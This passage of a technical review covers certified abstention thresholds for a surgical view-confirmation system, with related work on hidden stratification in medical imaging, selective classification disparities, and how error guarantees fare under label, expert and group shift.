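The 56% figure is a narrow majority, and the votes are not enough to fully test the model that produced it. The table also suggests that the objection gets stronger as scorers improve, because at least half the pool would accept 77% of the disputed videos that the ideal scorer confirms. If a hospital wants to know how its system would perform in panel audits, it should worry about the excess in any case. It has less reason to worry if it measures the system against the prevailing opinion of the profession,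 though it would need larger panels to find out how much less.

### Hidden groups in medical images

In medical imaging, a model's average performance can hide failures on some groups of patients. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognized subgroups within a class that may affect a model's performance. Its clearest example is a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for those who did not. Untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, but 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had a drain.

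Rare subgroups, subtle signs and poor labels can have a similar effect. A hip-fracture detector found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, the original labels marked only 60% of the cases with degenerative joint disease as abnormal. A network trained on those labels had an AUROC of 0.76 for these cases, compared with 0.91 overall.

Developers can look for such groups by labelling subclasses in advance, having a doctor review the errors, or clustering the network's internal features. Clustering worked for the chest drains, which were present in 17% of a high-error cluster and 84% of a low-error one. It did not separate the groups well in the bone and joint X-rays. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures do not always match the available metadata.

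Disputed cases are easier to find than most hidden groups if the dataset keeps individual votes, because the calibration votes identify them. Better training is less able to remove them, however. A network can learn to recognize a collapsed lung without a drain, but if half of the experts would accept a video, the choice of panel decides whether it is labeled positive, disputed or clear, and nothing in the video predicts which experts will be on the panel. A model that Xiang and colleagues trained to predict disagreement separated positive videos from disputed ones with an AUROC of only 0.63.

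### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

Abstention can increase differences in accuracy between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on five image and text datasets in which classifiers rely on misleading cues, such as a medical device that often appears alongside a disease. On all five, abstaining on the least confident cases raised average accuracy, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less or lost accuracy. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, reducing coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more.

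Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the confidence score when the classifier is right and the negative of that score when it is wrong. At threshold $\tau$, the classifier answers correctly on cases with a margin of at least $\tau$ and wrongly on cases with a margin of at most $-\tau$. Suppose one group's margins follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Its accuracy is 84% with no abstention and 96% at $\tau=1$. If another group's margins have a mean of −0.25 and the same standard deviation, the same threshold lowers its accuracy from 40% to 32%, because its most confident answers are usually wrong. They prove that for symmetric margin distributions with a suitable shape, such as the normal, abstention never lowers a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts at 50% or more, and never raises it if it starts lower.

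They also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but distributes them randomly across groups. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) concludes that handing uncertain cases to human decision-makers is not a neutral remedy, because uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups.

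In the surgical system, a stricter threshold can never raise the false-confirmation rate, even among disputed videos. This is an advantage over accuracy among answered cases, which Jones and colleagues measured and which can rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter.

Jones and colleagues greatly reduced the gaps with a training method that minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group. It requires group labels during training, but not when the classifier is used. The method works when a network can learn to do better on the neglected group, as it could for patients without a chest drain. For disputed videos, even a network that knew every expert share would exceed the average error rate, so errors on these videos have to be limited through the choice of threshold.

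## How can disputed cases be certified separately, and at what price?

Developers can limit errors on disputed cases by testing those cases as a separate group during calibration. Xiang and colleagues do this with a procedure they call certified confirmation, which produces a single threshold that must meet the same limit $\alpha$ in several groups at once.

### The certified-confirmation procedure

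The surgical system scores a video every second. To ignore brief spikes, it takes the lowest score of the last three seconds and confirms the view as soon as this value reaches the threshold. The highest such value in the 90-second window determines whether the system ever confirms, so calibration uses it as the video's score. The guarantee therefore covers every repeated check within a video, but not windows longer than 90 seconds.

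The researchers certify nine error rates. Eight are false-confirmation rates for all negative videos, disputed videos, and the negative videos from each of three device vendors and three countries. The ninth is the rate of premature confirmation among positive videos. A confirmation is premature if it comes before the first labelled frame in which a majority of the panel marks each criterion, because the system then relies on something the experts had not yet seen.

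The procedure has four steps:

1. List the scores in the calibration set as candidate thresholds, from strictest to most permissive.
2. At each candidate, count the errors $N_g$ among the $n_g$ calibration cases in each group $g$, and compute the p-value $p_g=P(\text{Bin}(n_g,\alpha)\le N_g)$.
3. Take the largest of these p-values.
4. If it is at most $\delta$, certify the candidate and move to the next one. Otherwise stop, and use the last threshold that passed.

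If any group has fewer than the 22 cases that a 10% limit requires at $\delta=0.1$, no candidate passes and the system never confirms.

Suppose a calibration set has 200 negative cases, 60 of them disputed, and the developers want to keep both the overall and the disputed false-confirmation rates at or below 10% with $\delta=0.1$.

| Threshold | False confirmations among all 200 | p-value | False confirmations among 60 disputed | p-value | Largest p-value |
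|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | below 0.001 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.8 | 3 | below 0.001 | 2 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 0.7 | 5 | below 0.001 | 3 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 0.093 | 8 | 0.858 | 0.858 |

The scan stops at 0.7 and returns 0.8. If the developers had tested only the overall rate, they would have certified 0.6, where the system wrongly confirms 13% of the disputed cases.

### Why the largest p-value needs no correction

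The nine tests at each threshold need no correction for multiplicity, because a threshold has to pass all nine, so extra tests make certification harder. If a threshold is unsafe, at least one group's true error rate exceeds $\alpha$, and the developers can certify the threshold only if that group's test wrongly passes it. This happens with probability at most $\delta$, whatever the other groups' p-values are. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for any number of risks in *Learn then Test*, and the intersection-union test for auditing vendors uses the same logic.

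The search over thresholds needs no correction either. Each of the nine error rates can only fall as the threshold rises, so the earlier argument for a single false-confirmation rate applies to the group that needs the highest threshold to bring its true error rate down to $\alpha$. Every unsafe threshold lies below that threshold, so the chance of certifying any of them is at most $\delta$. The developers don't need to know which group this is, because it depends on the population and not on the calibration sample.

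Xiang and colleagues prove, as the core of their validity theorem, that if the scorer does not depend on the calibration labels, and the calibration and future cases are independent draws from one population, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every certified error rate is at most $\alpha$.

A more cautious developer might divide $\delta$ among the nine groups. That would raise the minimum group size from 22 to 43 and lower the number of false confirmations allowed among the 135 disputed training videos from 8 to 5.

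Zhou and Wang divide $\delta$ this way, compute a threshold for each group, and use the strictest. Their method controls selective risk, which can rise as the threshold gets stricter, so the strictest threshold may not be safe for the other groups. For selective risk, it is safer to test all the groups at the same threshold and use the largest p-value in fixed-sequence testing. Stopping at the first failure is then essential. For false-confirmation rates, it only saves time, because the largest p-value never falls as the threshold loosens.

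### Disputed status matters only in calibration

The procedure produces a single threshold, and in the operating room the system only compares a video's score with it. The votes are needed only in calibration, to determine which cases count as disputed. The certificate limits how often the system confirms disputed videos in the deployment population, even though nobody can tell during an operation whether a panel would split over the video.

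Xiang and colleagues describe the statistical tools as standard. Their contribution is to apply them to a group that the system cannot observe in use, and to show why that group needs protection. They accept that, in use, certification amounts to a higher threshold, but a threshold chosen by convention may not be high enough. When the system confirmed every video whose estimated probability exceeded 0.5, it wrongly confirmed 14.8% of disputed videos with the frame scorer and 26.7% with the temporal scorer.

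### Other calibration rules on the development data

The researchers used cross-fitting on the 700 training videos to compare certified confirmation with other rules. They set $\alpha=10\%$ for every rule and $\delta=0.1$ for the high-probability rules. The table gives the results for the frame scorer.

| What the rule controls | All negatives confirmed | Disputed confirmed | Premature confirmations | Positives confirmed on time |
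|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate, on average | 9.9% | 20.7% | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| Overall rate, with high probability | 8.1% | 17.8% | 13.7% | 33.2% |
| Every group's rate, on average | 3.4% | 10.4% | 5.9% | 18.0% |
| Every group's rate, with high probability (certified) | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.9% | 10.7% |

As the previous section noted, controlling the overall error rate with high probability hardly lowers the error rate on disputed videos. Weighted conformal risk control, which counted each disputed error 5 or 11 times as heavily as a clear one, left that rate at 16–19%, because a low error rate on clear videos can still offset a high one on disputed videos in the weighted average. The certified rule kept every error rate it certified at or below 5.9% for all three scorers tested.

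The rule that controls each group's rate on average removes most of the excess and confirms more positives on time than the certified rule. But it can break a limit if a hospital's calibration set happens to be unrepresentative, as the earlier resampling experiment showed for the frame scorer. With the temporal scorer, it broke at least one limit in 19% of resamples, compared with 0.2% for the certified rule.

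To find out which limits most reduced the on-time rate, the researchers certified subsets of the nine error rates. With the frame scorer, the on-time rate was 33.2% under the overall limit alone. Adding the limit for disputed cases reduced it to 10.7%, and adding the other seven made no further difference. With the temporal scorer, a limit for one country was the most restrictive, and the on-time rate under the full certificate was 17.6%. A limit for a small group can reduce the on-time rate even if the system is no worse on that group, because smaller groups need a lower observed error rate to pass the test.

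With the frame scorer, lowering $\alpha$ from 20% to 5% reduced the certified rule's disputed rate from 14.1% to 2.2%, but it also reduced the share of positives confirmed on time from 28.3% to 8.8%. Xiang and colleagues regard even 10% as lax for a check before clipping.

### The test on 300 videos

Before downloading any test labels, the researchers fixed the protocol, models and thresholds and recorded cryptographic hashes of the 34 files involved, though no third party timestamped the record. They then evaluated the 300 test videos once, with the frame scorer as the primary scorer.

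| | Standard calibration | Certified rule | One-sided 95% upper bound, certified rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed videos confirmed | 8 of 39 (20.5%) | 2 of 39 (5.1%) | 15.3% |
| All negative videos confirmed | 25 of 238 (10.5%) | 7 of 238 (2.9%) | 5.5% |
| Premature confirmations | 7 of 62 (11.3%) | 2 of 62 (3.2%) | 9.8% |
| Positive videos confirmed on time | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) | – |

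Under standard calibration, the 95% interval for the false confirmation rate on disputed videos was 9.3% to 36.5%. If the true rate were 10%, eight or more false confirmations would occur only 3.7% of the time, which supports the claim that standard calibration exceeds the 10% limit on these videos. In all eight false confirmations, one of two criteria lacked a majority on the panel. In five, the panel did not agree that exactly two structures entered the gallbladder, the criterion most directly related to mistaking one structure for another.

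The evidence that the certified rule meets the limit is weaker. Its upper bound is 15.3%, so the true disputed rate could be above 10%. If the true rate were exactly 10%, the system would confirm two or fewer of 39 disputed videos about 24% of the time. Only a result of zero would have shown, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below 10%. The researchers also tested for a violation and found none, but they calculate that the test had only a 38% chance of detecting one if the true rate were 20%. The fall from eight false confirmations to two is also partly automatic, because both rules use the same scores and a stricter threshold could not have produced more.

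The test included fewer disputed videos than the 58 the researchers expected, because the mix of cases differed from the training set. Error estimates for the smaller groups are uncertain. For example, the certified rule wrongly confirmed 5 of one vendor's 36 negative videos, or 13.9%, with an upper bound of 27%.

Several later analyses used the test labels, so they are less convincing than the planned ones:

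- When the researchers resampled whole countries to allow for similarities between videos, the interval for the disputed rate was 0–10.5% under the certified rule and 6.7–33.3% under standard calibration. The excess under standard calibration is therefore less certain than the original p-value suggests.
- They counted a video as disputed whenever exactly one expert marked all three criteria, even if each criterion had a majority. Standard calibration then wrongly confirmed 12 of 46 disputed videos and the certified rule 4.
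- They recalibrated each of the system's five models using only videos that the model had not learned from. The counts for disputed videos were again 8 and 2, and the on-time rate under the certified rule was 4 of 62. Each model's threshold now had its own guarantee, apart from the problems of clustering and a changed case mix. But with $\delta=0.1$ for each model, the union bound ensures that all five hold together with a probability of only 50%.

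With the frame scorer, the rule that controls each group's rate on average confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed videos, the same number as the certified rule, and confirmed 11 positives on time instead of 6. With the temporal scorer, it wrongly confirmed 6 disputed videos (15.4%), compared with 3 for the certified rule.

With the frame scorer, 7 of the certified rule's 15 confirmations were still wrong, and five of those seven were clear negatives. With the temporal scorer, 6 of 19 were wrong. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a confirmation is only advisory and does not authorize the surgeon to clip or cut.

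### The price in sensitivity

The system can confirm many positives while confirming few disputed videos only if its score separates the two. Xiang and colleagues state this as a bound on any rule that wrongly confirms at most a fraction $\alpha$ of disputed videos. The rule's sensitivity cannot exceed that of the best possible test that uses the same information to tell positive videos from disputed ones and has a false-positive rate of $\alpha$. For a threshold on a single score, the ROC curve shows this limit by plotting the share of positives above each threshold against the share of disputed videos above it.

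If positive and disputed videos had normally distributed scores with the same spread, the highest sensitivity would be

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The frame scorer separates positive from disputed videos with an AUROC of 0.69. At $\alpha=10\%$, the formula gives a sensitivity of 28%. An AUROC of 0.87, which is the value for the ideal scorer in the fitted panel model, would give 62%.

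The small size of the calibration set lowers sensitivity further. With 135 disputed videos, the test allows 8 false confirmations, or 5.9%, and at that rate the formula gives a sensitivity of 19%. With ten times as many disputed videos, the test would allow about 8.9%, and sensitivity would rise to 26%. More calibration data could not raise it above 28% without a better score.

The results on the test videos were similar. In hindsight, no threshold on the frame scorer could have confirmed more than 24% of positives while keeping the disputed rate within 10%. The certified rule confirmed 13% with that scorer, including premature confirmations. With the temporal scorer, it confirmed 21%, the most that any threshold on that scorer could achieve within the limit.

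The 1,000-video example from the previous section shows how the price changes as recognition improves. One of its three scorers ranks the videos at random, one ranks them in two coarse groups, and one ranks them perfectly by expert share.

| Scorer | Positives confirmed, overall rate held at 10% | Positives confirmed, disputed rate held at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 10% |
| Coarse | 55% | 24% |
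| Ideal | 77% | 63% |

When disputed videos are protected, the coarse scorer loses more than half of its correct confirmations, but the ideal scorer loses less than a fifth. Xiang and colleagues prove a general result for scorers that are noisier or cleaner versions of one another. When developers hold the false-confirmation rate on disputed videos at $\alpha$, less noise never lowers sensitivity, and the overall false-confirmation rate also stays within $\alpha$. Better recognition then yields more correct confirmations, whereas under a fixed overall limit it also yields more errors on disputed videos. The theorem doesn't cover the margin for a finite calibration set or the limits on premature confirmation and other groups, so a more accurate scorer won't necessarily do better under the full certificate.

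It is unclear how much sensitivity a better scorer could recover in surgery. The fitted panel model gives 68% for an ideal scorer on the training data. Without that model, the vote counts are compatible with anything from 51% to 95%. Larger panels would narrow the range.

The researchers also tried to recover sensitivity without a better score, and mostly failed. Raising the threshold only for videos on which a model predicted that experts would disagree lowered sensitivity by 3.9 percentage points compared with a single threshold, because the predictions barely separated positive videos from disputed ones. Training the score on the number of experts who accepted each video raised sensitivity from 13% to 23%, but the on-time rate only from 11% to 13%. The model had learned to predict the view before it was visible, so the researchers added the limit on premature confirmation. They had originally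 planned to use a temporal model in the test, designed to rank videos better near the boundary, but it improved the on-time rate by one percentage point, with an interval from −3.6 to 5.6.

### Separate limits for each class

Other researchers set a separate error limit for each class. *SCRIB* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the N1 sleep stage is hard to classify but of great clinical interest, and that a classifier with a single limit on its overall risk abstains on it disproportionately often. Its method gives each class its own threshold, outputs every label whose score passes, and abstains if more than one label remains. It chooses the thresholds by penalizing any class whose error rate on validation data exceeds its target. The resulting error rates were usually within one percentage point of their targets, which is not a certificate that they stay below them.

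*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, by Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), also learns the decision regions. For each of two classes, the method finds a region that should contain all but a fraction $\alpha_j$ of that class's cases, and it abstains where the regions overlap. On simulated telescope data with a 5% limit for each class, its average error rates were 4.2% and 4.9%, and it abstained on 43% of cases, compared with 60% for an older method.

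The guarantee lets each error rate exceed its limit by a small amount that shrinks with more data. Kalan and colleagues show why some slack is necessary by constructing an example in which every available pair of regions with both error rates strictly below their limits abstains on every case, while a pair exactly at the limits never abstains. Choosing at random between a learned region and one that contains every case restores the exact limits, but only on average over the random choices.

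Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, give a high-probability certificate for both classes at once. They use two thresholds, assign one class below the lower threshold and the other above the upper one, and abstain in between. For each class $i$, they limit the error rate among answered cases that truly belong to it:

$$R_i=P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{class }i,\ \text{answered}).$$

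This rate can rise as a threshold gets stricter, so the simple argument used for false-confirmation rates doesn't apply. Rava and Gang instead bound the chance that any unsafe pair of thresholds passes, using a betting-style argument that covers the whole search without correcting for the number of pairs. In an application to predicting reoffending, they set a 25% limit on the error rate for both classes. A classifier that had to answer every case could keep only one class's error rate within that limit, and the other was well above it.

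Their criterion doesn't suit a system that only confirms or abstains. Every answer such a system gives on a negative case is wrong, so its error rate among answered negatives is 100% however rarely it confirms one. Separate error limits for the positive and negative classes also don't protect disputed cases, which are a subgroup of the negatives. The false-confirmation rate is already an error rate for the negative class, and it hides the errors on disputed cases.

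### Treating "disputed" as a label

Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, study groups that may depend on a case's label as well as its input. Their method outputs a set of labels for each case, applying a separate threshold to the candidate labels in each group. Developers could use it with three labels, "clear", "disputed" and "positive", and have the system confirm a case only when "positive" is the sole label in the set. If the sets omit "disputed" for at most 10% of disputed cases, the system wrongly confirms at most 10% of them. It does not need to be told which cases are disputed.

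This guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so it needs fewer cases. At a limit of 10%, nine cases in a group are enough for the method to choose an informative threshold, compared with 22 for the high-probability certificate. With fewer than nine, the method includes that group's label in every set, and the system never confirms. Aldirawi and Guo prove that this barrier extends beyond their method. With so few cases, any deterministic rule that uses only that group's data and is valid for every population must fall back on its most cautious setting if the calibration cases show no losses.

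### Methods that need to know the group in use

If the system can identify a case's group, developers can give each group its own threshold, so that a difficult group doesn't reduce coverage in an easy one. This would work for groups defined by camera vendor, because a hospital knows which camera it uses. Xiang and colleagues place *Fair Risk Control* (2024), which extends risk control to overlapping groups, among the methods that need to know a case's group. Such methods can't treat disputed videos separately, because the votes that define the group don't exist when the system has to decide.

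Separate thresholds can also create calibration problems. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* arranges groups in a tree and sends each question first to the most specific group with a certified threshold. A broader group receives only the questions that narrower groups left unanswered, which tend to be harder. If developers calibrate the broader group's threshold on all its questions, the threshold no longer controls the error rate on the questions that reach it. Calibrating each level on a separate part of the data, using only the questions that would reach that level, restores the guarantee. With four levels, each would have only about a quarter of the calibration cases.

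## Does the guarantee hold in a different population?

A certificate limits the error rate in the population from which the developers drew the calibration set. If a hospital in another country adopts the system, its patients, cameras and experts may all differ. Whether the limit still holds depends on what has changed.

| What changes | What stays the same | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of known groups | Cases and labels within each group | A limit certified for every group |
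| The inputs in general (covariate shift) | The label distribution for each input | Nothing in general |
| The class proportions (label shift) | The inputs within each class | A limit on the false-confirmation rate, but not on selective risk |
| The experts, or the standard they apply | The inputs | Nothing in general |
| Groups absent from calibration appear | Nothing the developers can count on | Nothing |

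### A different mix of cases

Suppose 10% of the answered cases come from a hard group with a 30% error rate, and the other 90% have an error rate of 3%. The selective risk is $0.1\times30\%+0.9\times3\%=5.7\%$. If the hard group grows to 40% of answered cases, the risk rises to 13.8%, although the classifier, the threshold and each group's error rate are the same. The risk exceeds a 10% limit once the hard group makes up more than about 26% of answered cases.

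Abstention gives some protection, because a system with a good score rejects a larger share of hard cases than of others. If the system answers 40% of hard cases and 90% of the others, the hard group has to grow from 20% to 60% of all cases to cause this rise in risk.

The overall risk is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If developers certify a 10% limit for every group, that limit also holds for the overall risk in any mix of those groups. A limit certified only for the overall risk may not hold if the mix changes.

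*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested this with three small language models answering school science questions. The researchers calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard. The table shows how often the error rate on the test questions exceeded a 10% limit, with $\delta=0.05$.

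| Model | One threshold, same mix | One threshold, more hard questions | Separate thresholds, more hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 11% |

The single threshold failed more often than the permitted 5% even without a shift, so the shift doesn't explain all the failures. The search over 100 thresholds without a correction and random variation in the test sets are more likely causes. The paper attributes the failures to the small calibration set, but a valid bound already allows for sample size.

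The researchers had defined difficulty by each model's own confidence, and that definition might have caused the single threshold's failure. When they used a different model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31–39% of trials, and the separate thresholds failed in 2–7%.

A shift can also reduce coverage. When the researchers applied a threshold from a harder set of exam questions to the science questions, Llama answered 29% of them and the other two models answered none. With a threshold calibrated on the science questions, Llama answered 70%.

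### Different class proportions

In label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the cases within each class look the same as before. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2018) gives the example of an outbreak, in which a disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same.

If only the share of negative cases changes, the false-confirmation rate stays the same because it is calculated from negative cases alone, but the selective risk changes. The system from the first section confirms 5% of negative cases and 20% of positive ones. With 800 negatives in 1,000 cases, it confirmed 40 negatives and 40 positives, so half of its confirmations were wrong. With 900 negatives, it confirms 45 negatives and 20 positives, so 69% of its confirmations are wrong.

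Label shift also changes the meaning of a confidence score. Suppose that 20% of cases are positive and that a case with a score of 90% does have a 90% chance of being positive. If the share of positives falls to 10%, the odds that this case is positive fall from 9:1 to 4:1, so its chance of being positive is 80%. Alexandari and colleagues point out that standard abstention rules use only the highest class probability and ignore class proportions.

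*Available Guardrails* measured how much a change in population increased selective risk in a classifier that sorts requests by intent. Out-of-scope requests, which match none of the intents, made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool. When the researchers raised that share to 30% without changing the thresholds, 24.7% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with a limit of 10%.

The surgical study had an unplanned label shift. Besides the drop in positive videos from 29% to 21%, disputed videos made up 27% of the negatives in the training set but only 16% in the test set. Xiang and colleagues note that if only the proportions of clear, disputed and positive videos change, the false-confirmation rate on disputed videos and the rate of premature confirmation stay the same. The overall false-confirmation rate changes because it mixes clear and disputed videos.

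Under standard calibration, the frame scorer wrongly confirmed 20.7% of disputed and 5.8% of clear training videos. If those rates had stayed the same, the smaller share of disputed videos in the test set would have lowered the overall rate from 9.9% to about 8.2%. Instead, the overall rate was 10.5%. The rate for disputed videos was almost unchanged at 20.5%, but the rate for clear videos rose to 8.5%. That rise is small enough to be chance, but it could also mean that the test videos differed in more than the share that were disputed.

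That could happen because votes define these classes. In the earlier example of 1,000 videos, 600 had an expert share of 0.1, 200 a share of 0.5 and 200 a share of 0.8. The coarse scorer, which separates only the first group from the other two, wrongly confirmed 23% of disputed videos. Suppose another hospital has 200 videos with a share of 0.1 and 400 with each of the higher shares. Panels of three would dispute almost the same number of videos, 237 instead of 240, but far more of the disputed videos would have a share of 0.5 or 0.8. With the same confirmation rule, the scorer would wrongly confirm 46% of the disputed videos. A certificate for disputed videos therefore relies on a typical disputed video having about as much expert support in the new hospital as in the calibration set.

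### Different experts

The error rate can also change when the inputs stay the same but the pool of experts differs. If support for an answer is 80% in one pool and 60% in another, the chance that a fresh panel of three experts rejects the answer rises from 0.104 to 0.352. Both pools have the same majority label, but that label would change if support fell below one half.

Xiang and colleagues describe differences in strictness with a Rasch model, a standard model from educational testing. Expert $e$ accepts a video with probability

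$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b_e)}},$$

where $\theta$ measures how convincing the video is and $b_e$ how strict the expert is. Suppose that the experts within each pool are equally strict, and those in the new pool are about one unit stricter. The table shows the effect on videos that the system confirms.

| Support in the old pool | Support in the stricter pool | Rejected by an old panel of three | Rejected by a stricter panel of three |
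|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 0.028 | 0.133 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.104 | 0.352 |
| 50% | 27% | 0.500 | 0.817 |

The false-confirmation rate stays the same under a label shift, but it changes when the panels become stricter or more lenient. In the original 1,000-video example, stricter panels would reject more of the videos the coarse scorer confirms, so its overall rate would rise from 10% to about 16% on the same videos. A more lenient pool would lower the rate.

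In pathology, different pools of experts sometimes apply different standards. *The importance of the concept and histological criteria* reports a study in which 29 Polish, German and Japanese pathologists examined the same 18 slides of tissue from the oesophagus. Western criteria require invasion of the surrounding tissue for a diagnosis of carcinoma, whereas Japanese criteria rely on abnormalities in the cells and their arrangement. Most Polish and German readers diagnosed dysplasia or a reactive change in most of the lesions that Japanese readers called noninvasive carcinoma. A classifier certified against Japanese labels would disagree with a German panel on many of these slides, even if it had learned the Japanese standard perfectly.

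Tissue removed later offers some evidence about the two standards. In many cases where the Western criteria led to a milder diagnosis from the biopsy, this tissue showed definite invasion. A hospital usually has no such check when it chooses which experts' labels to use.

Differences in training can also matter. *Multinational, Multicenter Evaluation of Prostate Cancer Tissue in Sub-Saharan Africa* compared eight general pathologists from five African countries with a specialist from the United States. The general pathologists assigned a higher grade than the specialist in 36% of cases and a lower one in 18%. Agreement rose from about 46% to 56% in a second round. The groups differed in country, specialism and probably experience with digital slides, so we can't tell which difference caused the disagreement. The reported pairs of readers agreed on whether cancer was present in 94–98% of cases.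 A certificate for detecting cancer would therefore probably transfer between these readers better than one for grading it.

Experts within one pool also differ in strictness. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine breast pathologists graded slides of an early form of breast cancer, and some tended to give lower grades and others higher. On a small panel, a single expert can change the data considerably. In the Endoscapes2023 surgical dataset, replacing the one lenient annotator with a stricter one could have removed the disagreement in 18 of the 20 disputed cases.

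Summary results can hide such differences. *Whose Gold?* (2026) studied labels from crowdworkers and screened domain experts who judged the outputs of language models. The models ranked in the same order under either group's labels, but the labels on individual items depended on the group. Two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items in one dataset, so a disagreement between an expert and a crowdworker on a single item is weak evidence of a difference between the groups. An error certificate is based on errors on individual items, so an unchanged ranking of models does not show that the certificate will transfer.

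Monitoring the inputs can't reveal a change of experts, because the inputs stay the same. *Available Guardrails* simulated a similar problem by turning some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors. A monitor that obtained labels for 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes.

Changing the classifier can invalidate its certificate too, even if the population and the experts stay the same. In the science-question study, the researchers set a threshold with one prompt and then asked the model to reason step by step. The error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold brought it down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Making the prompt's wording more formal hardly changed the error rate.

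### Groups that were absent from calibration

Developers can't calculate the effect of adding a new group if they never measured its error rate. Zhou and Wang tested how often certificates fail in this situation by simulating six groups that differed in how common errors were (5–45% of cases), how well the score detected them, and how high the scores were on average. With random splits, all six groups appeared in both the calibration and the test set. With grouped splits, they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three.

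The table shows how often each rule exceeded its limit in 100 trials, with average coverage in brackets. The certified rules were allowed to fail in 10% of trials.

| Rule and limit | Random split | Grouped split | Grouped split, strictest group's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound, 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Exact bound, 10% | 0% (64%) | 27% (62%) | 1% (2%) |
| Exact bound, 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
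| Betting bound, 10% | 0% (56%) | 16% (53%) | 0% (2%) |
| Betting bound, 20% | 1% | 29% | 3% |
| No certificate, 10% | 49% (80%) | 49% (83%) | 22% (61%) |

Across the limits tested, the certified rules failed in 9–30% of trials with grouped splits, compared with at most 1% with random splits. For the exact bound at a 10% limit, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 19–37%, well above the permitted 10%. The rules and the data were the same in both cases, so the failures come from the broken exchangeability assumption and not from the bounds.

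The results on real data were more mixed. For the detector of AI-generated images, Zhou and Wang calibrated on images from four generators and tested on those from three others. At a 20% limit, the exact bound failed in 6% of trials, which was more than with random splits but still within the permitted rate. For faulty machines, they left out whole machine types, and the bound failed in 18–26% of trials on three of the four scores at a 40% limit.

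A few hard groups caused nearly all of these failures. The image detector's AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.98, depending on the generator. At the 20% limit, the exact bound never failed when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators, but it failed in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. If the three test generators are chosen at random from seven, the chance of drawing all three hard ones is 1 in 35. The average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular deployment. A user who meets only those three generators should expect the limit to fail, although the 100% figure probably rests on few trials.

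For the machine sounds, valves were the hard group, with an AUC of 0.545. Using one of the scores, the exact bound failed in 63% of trials when the test set included valves and in none when it didn't.

Zhou and Wang's remedy from the previous section is to compute a threshold for each calibration group and use the strictest. In the simulation, this cut the failure rate at a 10% limit from 27% to 1%, but it also cut coverage from 62% to 2%. At a 20% limit, coverage fell from 90% to 28%. Each group has only 200 calibration cases. Even for the 20% limit, the exact bound requires 39 error-free answers at the top of each group's ranking, or a longer run with few errors. The hardest group seldom has such a run, and its threshold is applied to every group.

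Using the strictest group's threshold still gives no guarantee for a new group, which could be harder than any in the calibration set. It also requires valid error bounds. When the threshold was chosen without a certificate, the error rate still exceeded the 10% limit in 22% of trials.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) takes a similar approach for decision systems based on language models. For unfamiliar inputs, it uses the more cautious of two certified thresholds, one from ordinary data and one from data chosen to imitate a shift. The paper states that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts and reports measured failure rates instead. The next section covers methods that correct for a shift whose form or size is known.

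Some thresholds transfer well in practice. *CARE* (2026) limits omissions in machine-written medical summaries. When thresholds set on one dataset were applied to another, the measured omission rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other. *CARE* attributes this to its certified thresholds, which kept the rate far enough below the limit on the original data for the margin to absorb much of the shift. It still recommends recalibrating for a new domain.

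### Why no theorem covers the surgical system exactly

The theorem behind certified confirmation requires independent cases from one population and a scorer that doesn't depend on the calibration labels. Xiang and colleagues' deployed system meets neither condition.

Cross-fitting is part of the problem. The researchers chose one threshold from the scores of all 700 development videos. Each version of the scorer scored only videos it hadn't trained on, but it had learned from the labels of many other calibration videos, so the scorer and the calibration labels weren't independent. Calibrating each version separately, as described in the previous section, removes this dependence.

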